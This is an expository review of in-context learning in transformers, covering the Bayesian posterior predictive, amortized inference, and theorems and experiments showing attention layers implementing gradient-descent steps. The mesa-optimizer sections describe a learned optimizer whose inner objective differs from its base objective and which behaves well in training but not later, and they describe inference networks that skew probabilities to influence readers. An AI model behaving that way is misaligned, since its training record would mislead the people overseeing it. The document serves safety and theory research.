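# Learned in-context optimization in transformers and what it shows about inference networks

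## In-context learning, inference networks and mesa-optimizers

In-context learning occurs when a neural network's predictions improve as it reads more of its input, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Large language models do this when a few examples in a prompt improve the next answer. Researchers who train small networks on simple problems have found that some of these networks improve by running a learning algorithm of their own as they read. Some of the algorithms resemble gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks by reducing error step by step. Others give the same answers as Bayesian statistics.

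The finding matters for AI safety as well as for machine learning theory. An error-reducing algorithm inside a trained network is a form of optimization that nobody programmed, and some safety proposals rely on networks that are supposed to only predict.

### How a transformer makes a prediction

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in many of the small experiments, single numbers or coin tosses. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and keeps one vector for every position in the sequence. Each layer in turn computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them, so an early layer's output remains available to later layers unless another layer cancels it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

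A typical layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. This lets a position holding the word "it" draw on a noun several words back. The second part is a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

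A network's weights stay fixed during a forward pass, which is one run from input to output. If the network runs a learning algorithm during that pass, the algorithm's intermediate results must therefore be stored in the residual stream, and the number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence.

Translation gives a simple example of in-context learning. Given the prompt "sea: mer, house: maison, dog:", a capable language model assigns a high probability to "chien", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. With the same weights, the model continues "grass: green, coal: black, snow:" with "white". In both cases, only the examples specify the task.

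### Why log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

A short argument from probability theory explains why training on prediction alone should produce this behaviour. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for networks that carry a memory from one token to the next. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter version and applies it to transformers too.

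In this setting, each training step draws a task θ from a task prior P(θ), uses it to generate a sequence, and adjusts the network's weights to lower its log loss on that sequence. The network is given the sequence but not the task. The log loss of a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token.

Now fix some opening x and consider all the training sequences that begin with it. Write p(y) for the share of them in which y comes next, and q(y) for the network's probability of y. The average loss at this point splits into two terms:

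−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the best possible network outputs p.

It remains to work out what p is. The sequences that begin with x come from different tasks, and by Bayes' rule the share that comes from task θ is P(θ | x), which is proportional to P(θ) P(x | θ). Hence

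p(y) = Σ P(θ | x) P(y | θ, x)

where the sum runs over all tasks. This is the posterior predictive: the average of the predictions of all hypotheses, each weighted by its probability given the data seen so far. Nobody has to calculate a posterior during training. As Ortega and colleagues point out, the sampling procedure applies Bayes' rule by itself, because a task that rarely produces the opening x rarely contributes a sequence that begins with it.

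A coin makes this concrete. Let each training sequence come from a new coin whose probability of heads, b, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A network reads four tosses, three heads and one tail. A coin of bias b produces any particular order of those tosses with probability b³(1 − b), so the posterior density is 20b³(1 − b), the factor 20 making it integrate to one. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of b under this density:

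20 ∫ b⁴(1 − b) db = 20 (1/5 − 1/6) = 2/3

In general the answer is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), Laplace's rule of succession, which here gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. The observed frequency, 3/4, is a worse prediction because many of the coins that show three heads in four tosses have a bias well below 3/4. Predicting 3/4 gives an expected log loss of about 0.654 on the next toss, compared with 0.637 for predicting 2/3. The difference is much larger after four heads in a row. The observed frequency then gives tails a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite if the next toss is tails, while Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6.

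The coin example also shows why the best predictor has to learn in context. Before the first toss, it can only predict heads with probability 1/2. As it sees more tosses, its prediction moves towards the coin's true bias, while its weights stay the same. Ortega and colleagues bound the extra loss from not knowing the task at the start, compared with a predictor that does know it. For a countable set of tasks, this extra loss, averaged over t tokens, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. With eight equally likely tasks, for instance, the total extra loss is at most three bits, however long the sequence.

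Genewein and colleagues note that a trained network reaches the Bayesian ideal only if it is expressive enough to represent the posterior predictive and its training converges. *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference For Prediction* (2018) shows that if the network can represent only a restricted family of predictions, minimizing the log loss selects the member of that family closest to the true predictive in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Inputs unlike the training data are a further difficulty. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it happens to generalize, which the derivation does not guarantee. For large language models, the task prior is also unknown. Genewein and colleagues expect such models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but list limited data, limited expressivity and imperfect optimization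 among the reasons a given model may fall short.

### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation determines the best predictor's output but not which computation inside the network produces it, and for the coin there are several candidates.

A network could count heads and tails and apply Laplace's rule. It could also carry a list of possible biases, reweight the list after every toss and take the average. A third option is to find the bias b by optimization. After three heads and one tail, the network would start from any guess for b and move uphill in small steps on the function 4 log b + 2 log(1 − b), whose coefficients are the numbers of heads and tails, each increased by one. The slope is zero where 4/b = 2/(1 − b), which is at b = 2/3. If the search ran to the end, this network would give the same answer as one that counts, and no test of their answers on coin sequences could tell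 them apart.

Ortega and colleagues examined one such predictor, a small recurrent network (a network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory) with 20 memory cells, trained on sequences of ten tosses. In theory, the predictor needs only a grid of memory states, one for each pair of head and tail counts, so that heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state. A two-dimensional projection of the trained network's memory closely resembled that grid, which is evidence that this network counts. But the training objective does not force a network to find the smallest set of states, and the researchers warn that training runs with different random starting weights can produce different internal mechanisms. Claims about a network's algorithm therefore need evidence from its internals, because agreement with the posterior predictive is evidence only about its behaviour.

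### Amortized inference

For most realistic problems, nobody can calculate the posterior predictive exactly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with wet grass. The probability that grass is wet, given rain, is easy to state, but calculating the probability of rain, given wet grass, requires a sum over every other way the grass could have become wet, including snow, sleet and sprinklers. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unstated facts. Sampling methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which move randomly among possible explanations, can approximate the sum, but they are often slow and must start again for each question.

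In amortized inference, an engineer trains a network once to output approximate posterior answers directly, and afterwards answering each question takes only a forward pass. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes this as teaching a general-purpose function approximator to do the inference in place of Bayesian calculation. Its example is a network that takes the lengths of several insects of one species and outputs a distribution over the next one's length.

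An inference network is a network trained in this way to map data and a question to a posterior probability, or to a sample from the posterior. The coin predictor is a small example, in which the data are the tosses so far and the question is always whether the next toss will be heads. In larger inference networks too, the training target specifies the answers but not the method the network learns for computing them.

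### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) supplied terms for the case in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. The base optimizer is the learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, that searches for network weights with a low training loss. The training loss is the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, called the mesa-objective.

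On this definition, being an optimizer is a matter of internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, yet it searches for nothing; the optimizing happened earlier, in the person who designed it. By the same standard, the coin predictor that climbs towards 2/3 might qualify and the one that counts would not, although their outputs agree. (How much search, and over what, a system needs before the word applies is a matter of dispute.)

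Hubinger and colleagues worried that training may produce a powerful optimizer where the programmers wanted none, and that such a system may take extreme actions outside its intended use. They also worried about the optimizer's inner objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the inner objective is whatever led to good scores in training, and the two can differ in new conditions. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red can score perfectly with an inner objective of reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate to the objects just as skillfully. In the worst case they consider, a capable mesa-optimizer behaves well during training although its inner objective differs from the base objective, so its good training record does not show how it will behave later.

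The argument was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that the conditions under which training finds mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood. Most of their examples involve agents. Their definition does not exclude a network trained only to predict, though such a network looks like a milder case.

### Scientist AI and the questions for the evidence

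Scientist AI is a proposed system of this predictive sort, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents. It would estimate the probability of statements about the world, and it is meant to have no goals. In the original plan, a world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, a neural network trained by amortized inference, answers questions by approximating the average over those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component more precisely, as a Predictor that estimates the posterior probability of a statement, given a context and a fixed dataset. Most text enters that dataset as a record that some source made a claim, so the Predictor must still infer whether the claim is true. Training must also be consequence-invariant, which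 means that it never selects a predictor for the effects of deploying its predictions. The paper adds a formal argument that such training is unlikely to yield a dangerous Predictor. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates whether an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from the developer LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the work as under way, with much left to do.

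Inner optimizers can threaten such a design only if a network can optimize internally. A mathematical construction can show that this is possible by giving weights with which a transformer's layers carry out the steps of an optimization algorithm. But gradient descent may never find such weights. To learn whether trained networks do optimize, researchers have to compare the computations inside these networks with rival algorithms that would give the same predictions.

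If some trained networks do optimize, their objectives may refer only to their inputs. The coin predictor that searches for 2/3 has an objective that refers only to the tosses it is given, and a search for the best fit to the data in a prompt refers only to that data. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about objectives that extend to the real world. An inference network with a consequence-directed objective, one that ranks outputs by their effects on the world, would adjust its probabilities to influence the people who read them. Evidence that a network contains an optimizer is not enough to show that the optimizer has a consequence-directed objective.

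## What the mathematics proves about attention and gradient descent

Two kinds of theorem link attention to gradient descent: constructions, which supply suitable weights, and training theorems. A training theorem starts from an architecture and a distribution of tasks, and describes the weights that minimize the base objective or the weights that training reaches. Almost all of these theorems concern linear regression, and most concern linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax. (The softmax is the step that turns query–key scores into weights. A linear layer multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results.)

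### One attention layer as one gradient step

The simplest construction is due to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. In their setting a prompt consists of examples, each an input x with a label y, and a query input whose label the network has to predict. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the query 3. A linear model predicts wx for some weight w, and its squared error on the two examples is

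L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 3)²

The slope of L is 5w − 8. Gradient descent moves w against the slope, so a step of size 0.1 from w = 0 leads to w = 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The prediction for the query is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the squared error over the examples, and in their notation the same step has size 0.2.)

The 8 in the slope is the sum of input times label, 1 × 2 + 2 × 3. Regrouping the factors turns the prediction into a sum over the examples:

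0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 3 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (6 + 18) = 2.4

Each term is a label times the product of its input and the query input. A linear attention layer computes exactly this sum if its keys are the example inputs, its query is the query input, its values are the labels, and its output matrix scales the result by 0.1. The weight 0.8 does not appear in the network, because the layer computes the prediction directly from the examples.

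A second step uses the errors that remain after the first. Raising w by 0.8 has the same effect on an example's error as lowering its label by 0.8x, so in the construction the layer can keep w at 0 and change the labels instead.

Each token holds a pair (x, y), with (3, 0) for the query. The layer computes the attention sum at every position and subtracts it from the second entry. At the first example the sum is 0.1 × [2 × (1 × 1) + 3 × (2 × 1)] = 0.8, so the label 2 becomes 1.2. The label 3 becomes 1.4, and the query's entry becomes −2.4. A second layer with the same weights uses the labels 1.2 and 1.4, and subtracts a further 0.1 × (1.2 × 3 + 1.4 × 6) = 1.2 at the query, which leaves −3.6. Flipping the sign gives 3.6, the same prediction as the weight 1.2 that two steps of gradient descent produce.

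| Layers | Weight w | Labels left at the two examples | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2, 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8, 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6, 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Limit | 1.6 | 0.4, −0.2 | 4.8 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to the least-squares weight, 1.6, where the slope 5w − 8 is zero. The calculation works the same way for inputs with many dimensions, with dot products in place of products.

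The construction depends on two features of its set-up. Each token must already hold an input together with its label. In an ordinary sequence, the two would arrive as separate tokens, and an earlier layer would have to join them. The query token must also not count as an example. By the second layer its label entry is −2.4, and without a mask the layer would treat (3, −2.4) as a third data point.

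Dropping the softmax also matters, because softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the labels, which is not a gradient step. With the same keys, query and values, a softmax layer would give the two examples weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, favouring the one with the higher score, and output 2.95. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, compares softmax attention to a kernel smoother, a classical method that predicts by averaging nearby training values.

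### Predicting the next element of a sequence

Language models receive only a sequence to continue, with no labelled examples, but the numbers above also fit this case. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, consecutive elements form the training pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the last element, 3, is the query.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the construction to such sequences. They consider a linear model that predicts each element s_{k+1} as Φs_k, where Φ is a matrix (or, in the example, a number). The inner objective at position t is the squared error on the sequence so far:

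L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φs_k‖², summed over k from 1 to t − 1

Proposition 1 assumes that the token at position t holds an initial prediction Φ₀s_t, the current element s_t and the previous element s_{t−1}. The keys are the previous elements and the query is the current one. Each value is an error, the difference between an element and Φ₀'s prediction of it. With weights that produce these keys, queries and values, one linear attention layer changes the initial prediction exactly as one gradient step on L_t would. For the sequence 1, 2, 3 with Φ₀ = 0 and a step size of 0.1, the layer again predicts 2.4. The layer makes this update at every position in parallel. At the second position only the pair (1, 2) is available, so the updated weight is 0.2 and the prediction is 0.4.

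Stacking such layers does not reproduce gradient descent, as the two labelled examples show. Without a causal mask, the first layer corrected both labels using the weight 0.8. With a causal mask, the first example can attend only to itself, so the layer corrects its label using the weight 0.2, and 2 becomes 1.8. The second label still becomes 1.4. The next layer then adds 0.1 × (1.8 × 3 + 1.4 × 6) = 1.38 to the prediction, bringing it to 3.78, while gradient descent gives 3.6. Adding more identical layers does not remove the discrepancy. The prediction settles at 4.5, which corresponds to the weight 1.5. That weight fits the second example perfectly but is not the least-squares solution. Von Oswald and colleagues call the stacked version a biased algorithm and, citing an analysis by Ding and colleagues, expect it to be slower than the same number of ordinary gradient steps.

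Proposition 2 avoids the bias through preconditioning, which rescales the directions of a gradient step so that fewer steps are needed. In the example, the least-squares prediction is (8/5) × 3 = 8 × (3/5) = 4.8. If the network first replaces the query 3 with 3/5 = 0.6, a single gradient step of size 1 from zero gives the same prediction, 8 × 0.6 = 4.8.

Linear attention cannot divide by 5, but it can approach 3/5 by repeated correction. If z starts at 0 and each layer adds 0.1 × (3 − 5z), z takes the values 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, approaching 0.6. The product 5z equals 1 × (1 × z) + 2 × (2 × z), which is an attention sum with the raw inputs as both keys and values. Because every layer uses the raw inputs again, no position depends on an earlier position's unfinished correction, and the causal mask does no harm.

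In several dimensions, the division becomes multiplication by the matrix (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹, where the columns of S are past elements. The term I/λ comes from a penalty on large weights, so the target is ridge regression. In the example, adding a penalty of ½w² to the squared error lowers the best weight from 1.6 to 8/6, or about 1.33. Proposition 2 guarantees that suitable weights exist for a stack of linear attention layers to approximate the ridge solution, with an error that shrinks as layers are added. The network reaches the exact solution only in the limit of many layers.

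The same paper introduces an attention layer, the mesa-layer, that computes the ridge solution exactly in one pass by updating the inverse matrix as each token arrives. Engineers have to build this layer into the architecture. It can also be used to test whether a network was already approximating least squares, since replacing standard layers with it should improve such a network.

The constructions also extend to sequences that show only a few coordinates of a hidden state that evolves linearly. One observation may not determine the next in this case. But if each token bundles the last k observations, and these contain at least as many numbers as the hidden state, a linear map from one bundle to the next generally exists, and the same constructions apply. An earlier attention layer can form the bundles by copying.

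### Other constructions, and the gap between existence and training

Researchers have found transformer weights that implement many algorithms, including gradient descent. According to von Oswald and colleagues' first paper, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) use several layers in sequence, including feed-forward layers, to carry out one gradient step with weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the regression weight a little at each step. This shrinkage comes from the gradient of the ridge penalty, so repeated steps lead to the ridge solution. In the running example with the penalty ½w², the weight goes from 0 to 0.8, then to 1.12, and approaches 1.33.

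Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) report in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that Bai and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers can implement various statistical algorithms and procedures for choosing among models. In the two-example prompt, the choice of model changes the prediction. The best-fitting line through the origin has weight 1.6 and predicts 4.8 at x = 3, but the line y = x + 1 passes through both points exactly and predicts 4. Zhao points out that a short prompt may fit several families of tasks, and that the best predictor specializes only once the examples single out a family.

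None of this is evidence about which weights training produces, because weights also exist for bad learning rules. Changing the scaling factor in the one-layer construction from 0.1 to −0.1 makes the layer take a step of gradient ascent, which increases the error, and predict −2.4. The proof that weights exist for descent works equally well for ascent. Zhao also gives an informal theorem that transformers can approximate any continuous learning rule, including absurd ones, on a bounded set of prompts.

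Von Oswald and colleagues said it was unclear whether optimization finds weights like those Akyürek and colleagues constructed. A construction is still useful to an experimenter because it specifies which numbers to look for inside a trained network.

### The best single layer

Theorems about training need a task prior. In the standard version, each training prompt has its own true weight vector w, whose coordinates are independent standard normals. The n example inputs and the query input come from a normal distribution, each label is exactly w·x, and the base objective is the squared error on the query. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proved that a single linear attention layer achieves the lowest possible loss with weights that carry out one preconditioned gradient step.

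Under this formula, with one-dimensional inputs of variance λ, the layer estimates w by multiplying each input by its label, summing over the n examples, and dividing by (n + 2)λ. Least squares would divide the same sum by the sum of the squared inputs, which differs from prompt to prompt. A single linear layer cannot divide by a quantity it has computed from the prompt, so the best it can do is divide by a constant that works well on average.

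For the two examples, a layer trained on standard normal inputs would divide 8 by 4, giving a weight of 2 and a prediction of 6, whereas least squares divides by 5. The layer overshoots because 1 and 2 are large inputs for its training distribution, in which the squares of two inputs add up to 2 on average. The constant 4 is larger than that average because squared error penalizes occasional large overshoots heavily, so a smaller step gives a lower average error.

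With several dimensions, preconditioning becomes necessary. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another. A long prompt then makes the plain gradient four times as strong in the first direction for the same true weight, and no single step size suits both. The optimal layer takes the gradient, averaged over the examples, and divides its component in each direction i by

λ_i + (λ_i + Σ λ_k)/n

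where λ_i is the variance in that direction and the sum runs over all directions. For long prompts this is close to λ_i, which removes the imbalance. For short prompts the second term shrinks the step. Ahn and colleagues compare this to a regularizer that adapts to the amount of data.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, reached a similar result for regression data with noisy labels. In their setting every weight setting with the lowest loss implements one plain gradient step. They also give the step size. One step from zero produces the estimate ηXᵀy, where the rows of X are the inputs and y lists the labels, and the best η is

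η = E[ŵ·Xᵀy] / E[‖Xᵀy‖²]

Here ŵ is the ridge regression solution for the prompt and E denotes an average over prompts. This is the value of η that brings the single step as close as possible, in mean square, to the ridge solution. The base objective thus rewards approximating ridge regression, and a gradient step is the best approximation that this architecture permits. (Ridge regression is in turn the Bayesian estimate for normally distributed weights and noise.)

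### Training that reaches the optimum

Training may fail to reach a minimum that exists. Even for a single linear attention layer, the loss is not convex because the layer multiplies one weight matrix by another, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor solution.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training converges to a global minimum with the same preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues found. Their proof assumes that training follows gradient flow, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and that the loss is an exact average over infinitely many prompts. It also assumes that the initial weights are small, with most entries set to zero and the rest random but balanced between the two matrices. Zhang and colleagues leave other random initializations to future work.

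The result also shows that the length of the training prompts limits the learned algorithm. Suppose one-dimensional training prompts contain N examples with standard normal inputs. On a very long test prompt, the trained layer estimates the weight as N/(N + 2) times its true value, so a layer trained with N = 2 predicts half the correct value, and one trained with N = 20 still falls about 9% short. Ordinary least squares recovers the exact weight from one noiseless example with a non-zero input. In general, Zhang and colleagues bound how much the layer's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor. Their bound is the sum of a term of order 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt, and a term of order 1/N², which more test examples cannot reduce.

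On long enough prompts, the trained layer comes close to the best linear fit whatever distribution the true weights come from, and even if the labels are noisy. Changing the distribution of the inputs is much more harmful. If all inputs in a prompt are three times as large as in training, their squares are nine times as large but the layer's divisor stays the same, so its estimate of the weights is nine times too large.

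Zhang and colleagues proved that training on prompts with varied input distributions does not fix this weakness in a single linear layer, although the larger nonlinear transformers they tested were more robust. A network that had learned least squares would not have this weakness, because it would compute a new divisor for each prompt.

### Several layers

The theorems are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues restrict the weights so that each layer compares inputs and changes only label entries. Every such network performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent per layer, so training determines only the preconditioners. For two layers, standard normal inputs and symmetric preconditioners, they prove that at least one lowest-loss setting uses diagonal preconditioners, meaning gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate.

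For networks with more layers, the researchers could only describe critical points, which are weight settings where the loss has zero slope in every direction. Training can stop at a critical point, but the point may be a saddle, which training normally leaves. The theorem assumes inputs with covariance matrix Σ and true weights with covariance Σ⁻¹. It shows that among networks whose preconditioners are all multiples of Σ⁻¹, some have a loss slope arbitrarily close to zero. The researchers proved that other critical points can exist, but not that these networks have the lowest loss. In their experiments, three-layer networks ended up near the predicted weights with a loss close to zero, which suggests a global minimum but does not prove one.

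If the layers may also change the inputs, the critical points correspond to a different algorithm, which von Oswald and colleagues had earlier named GD++. Each layer takes a gradient step and also shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. For example, if the inputs have variances of 4 and 1 in two directions, multiplying each direction by one minus a tenth of its variance reduces the variances to 1.44 and 0.81. The ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.8, so later gradient steps make more even progress. Even in this simple family, "gradient descent" covers more than one algorithm, and which one emerges depends on how constrained the weights are.

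*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) obtains a stronger result by changing the architecture to a looped transformer, which passes its data through one layer L times, reusing the same weights. It proves that, with normally distributed inputs, noiseless labels and a restricted form of weight matrix, any network with the lowest loss carries out L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to Σ⁻¹. It also proves that gradient flow gets close to this minimum when Σ is the identity matrix and training starts without the extra term that would alter the inputs.

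The theorem on the lowest-loss network applies only to very long prompts. For L passes over n examples with d-dimensional inputs, it requires 8Ld²/√n to be at most 2^(−2L), so two passes over five-dimensional inputs would need about 41 million examples. The result may hold under a much weaker condition, but the theorem does not cover the short prompts used in experiments or ordinary transformers, which have separate weights in each layer.

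### When training on sequences yields a different algorithm

The theorems so far concern labelled examples and a loss on the query alone. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies next-element prediction, which is closer to language modelling. Each element of a sequence is a vector. At each step, every coordinate is multiplied by a fixed complex number of absolute value one, so it rotates without changing size. The network is one causal linear attention layer. Its tokens already combine neighbouring elements, as Proposition 1 requires, and its initial weight matrices have a diagonal structure.

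Whether training finds the construction depends on the first element of the sequence. Zheng and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to the weights of Proposition 1 when certain averages of products of that element's different coordinates are zero. This holds, for example, when the coordinates are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and finite moments. The trained layer then takes one plain gradient step from zero on the squared error of the sequence so far.

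If the first element is always a vector of ones, these averages are not zero, and the researchers proved that training does not lead to a plain gradient step. It does so only if they keep the off-diagonal weights fixed during training. Their simulations suggest that the unconstrained layer learns something like a preconditioned step.

Even where training does find gradient descent, the predictions can be poor. For a normally distributed first element, the trained layer's prediction is on average one fifth of the true value, even with long training sequences and however much context it receives at test time. The reason is again the fixed step size. On a long sequence, the layer predicts the correct next value of a coordinate multiplied by cx², where x is the coordinate's initial value and c is a learned constant. The base objective is lowest at

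c = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶] = 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²)

where σ² is the variance. The average of x² is σ², so the average multiplier is 1/5. Large coordinates dominate the squared error, and this c gives an exact prediction only where x² is five times its average.

In the regression setting, long prompts helped because fresh inputs average out to a known variance. Here the coordinate sizes stay fixed within each sequence but differ between sequences, and a single layer cannot adjust its step size to them. Zheng and colleagues give one case where the same step size suits every sequence, which is when the first element has a single non-zero coordinate, always of the same size. The trained layer then recovers the true next element in the limit of long sequences.

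This result gives a reason to doubt that better prediction must come with a more complete optimizer. The layer takes exactly the step that the mesa-optimization hypothesis predicts and reaches the lowest loss its architecture allows, but it is still wrong by a factor of five on average. Deeper stacks could do better, for example with the preconditioning of Proposition 2, but this theorem does not show that training would find such a solution.

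### Softmax attention and nonlinear tasks

The training theorems above all leave out the softmax. Ahn and colleagues analysed a single nonlinear layer that applies a ReLU to the attention scores, setting negative ones to zero. For standard normal inputs and weights, and with one row of the query–key matrix fixed at zero, they found a global minimum of the same form as in the linear case. The ReLU removes about half the examples for any given query, and the best scaling factor approaches 2 instead of 1 as prompts grow longer, which makes up for the missing half. The layer still takes a gradient step, but on a subset of the examples that depends on the query. For the softmax itself, they report only von Oswald and colleagues' experimental finding that it generally worsens predictions on linear regression unless the network has more attention heads.

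A purely linear layer is also limited on nonlinear tasks. Suppose the inputs x are standard normal and each label is x². The effects of positive and negative inputs on the linear fit cancel, so the best linear predictor through the origin is zero, and the layer Zhang and colleagues trained would learn almost nothing even from a very long prompt.

Von Oswald and colleagues showed in their first paper that feed-forward layers can overcome this limitation. For example, if the label is a linear function of x², a feed-forward layer can compute x² from x, and attention can then take its gradient step as before. Training fixes the features, and only the linear model on top of them adapts to the prompt. Such a network can learn in context any linear function of its features, but the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist.

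## Experiments that open up small trained transformers

Theorems about idealized training don't establish what ordinary training produces. To find out, researchers train small transformers on artificial tasks with known best answers and compare the networks with standard algorithms. Some experiments compare only predictions, while others also examine weights and intermediate results.

### Predictions that match least squares

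In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer softmax transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20-dimensional inputs. Every training prompt had a new weight vector and new inputs, all drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the network predicted each label from the examples before it. The researchers scaled the squared error so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Least squares recovers the function exactly from 20 noiseless examples, while the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

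Memorization cannot explain these numbers. The network was trained on about 32 million weight vectors, but even the best of them would give an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. When Garg and colleagues trained a network on only 10,000 weight vectors, the best of which would give an error of about 0.5, the network did about as well.

The 12-layer network matches least squares less closely on prompts unlike those in training. With 40 noiseless examples, least squares makes no error at any scale. Tripling the weight vector raised the network's error to only 0.028, but tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, and shrinking them to a third raised it to 0.30. The network therefore does not compute least squares for arbitrary inputs. The single linear layer in Zhang and colleagues' theorem also loses accuracy when the inputs are rescaled, because its step size suits only one scale of input.

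Making the same errors as a known algorithm is better evidence that a network uses that algorithm than getting the same correct answers. Garg and colleagues trained a network on noiseless labels, then tested it on noisy ones. With noisy labels, the error of least squares rises as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions, then falls again. The network's error had the same bump, although the two curves agreed less closely there.

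The same recipe worked for functions that are harder to learn. For linear functions with only three non-zero weights out of 20, the network's error after ten examples was 0.09, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a standard method for such problems. For small decision trees, the network's error after 100 examples was 0.12, while that of XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program, was 0.62. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it was given only the signs of the inputs, which are all that matter for these trees. Because no known algorithm does as well as the network on these trees, comparing predictions cannot identify the network's method.

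### Finding the best-matching algorithm

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tested networks on prompts where the candidate algorithms disagree. The main network had 16 layers and read up to 40 examples with eight-dimensional inputs. With fewer than eight noiseless examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly, and least squares conventionally picks the shortest. The network's predictions agreed with that choice. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between the network's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01. Nearest-neighbour averaging, a single gradient step and a single pass of gradient descent through the examples all matched the network's predictions much less well.

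The researchers then added noise to the training labels. If the noise has variance σ² and the true weights have variance τ², the Bayesian estimate is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². At every noise level they tried, this penalty best described the network's predictions.

The best-matching algorithm also depended on the network's depth, even without noise. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Ridge regression is not the best answer on noiseless data, so the shallow networks probably fell short of least squares because they had too few steps of computation.

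These tests can rule out an algorithm, but they cannot distinguish between algorithms that make the same predictions on the test data. Gradient descent that starts at zero and runs to convergence reaches the same shortest weight vector as solving least squares directly, so the match with least squares supports both equally. The result also depends on which candidates are tested. For the one-layer networks, a gradient step was the best candidate but still described their predictions poorly.

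### Comparing trained weights with the construction

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues compared weights as well as predictions, because models with similar predictions could still use different algorithms. They trained a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1. As a control, they gave an identical layer the constructed weights for one gradient step and tuned its step size on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 further tasks, the trained layer had the same loss as the control. The two layers' predictions were nearly the same, as were the linear models they implied.

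Doubling a linear layer's query–key product and halving its output–value product leaves its output unchanged, so two layers can have different weights and compute the same function. The researchers therefore rescaled the weights before comparing them, and the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. When the researchers averaged the two sets of weights, the resulting layer had the same loss as both originals. Averaging two networks that work in different ways usually produces a worse one, so this result is stronger evidence that the two layers work in the same way than their matching predictions are.

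The two layers also failed in similar ways. When inputs came from a wider range than in training, both layers' errors rose quickly because the step size no longer suited the data. Training had applied each layer's update only once, and both layers diverged when von Oswald and colleagues applied it repeatedly. Scaling every update to 0.75 of its size let both steadily reduce the error over 50 repetitions.

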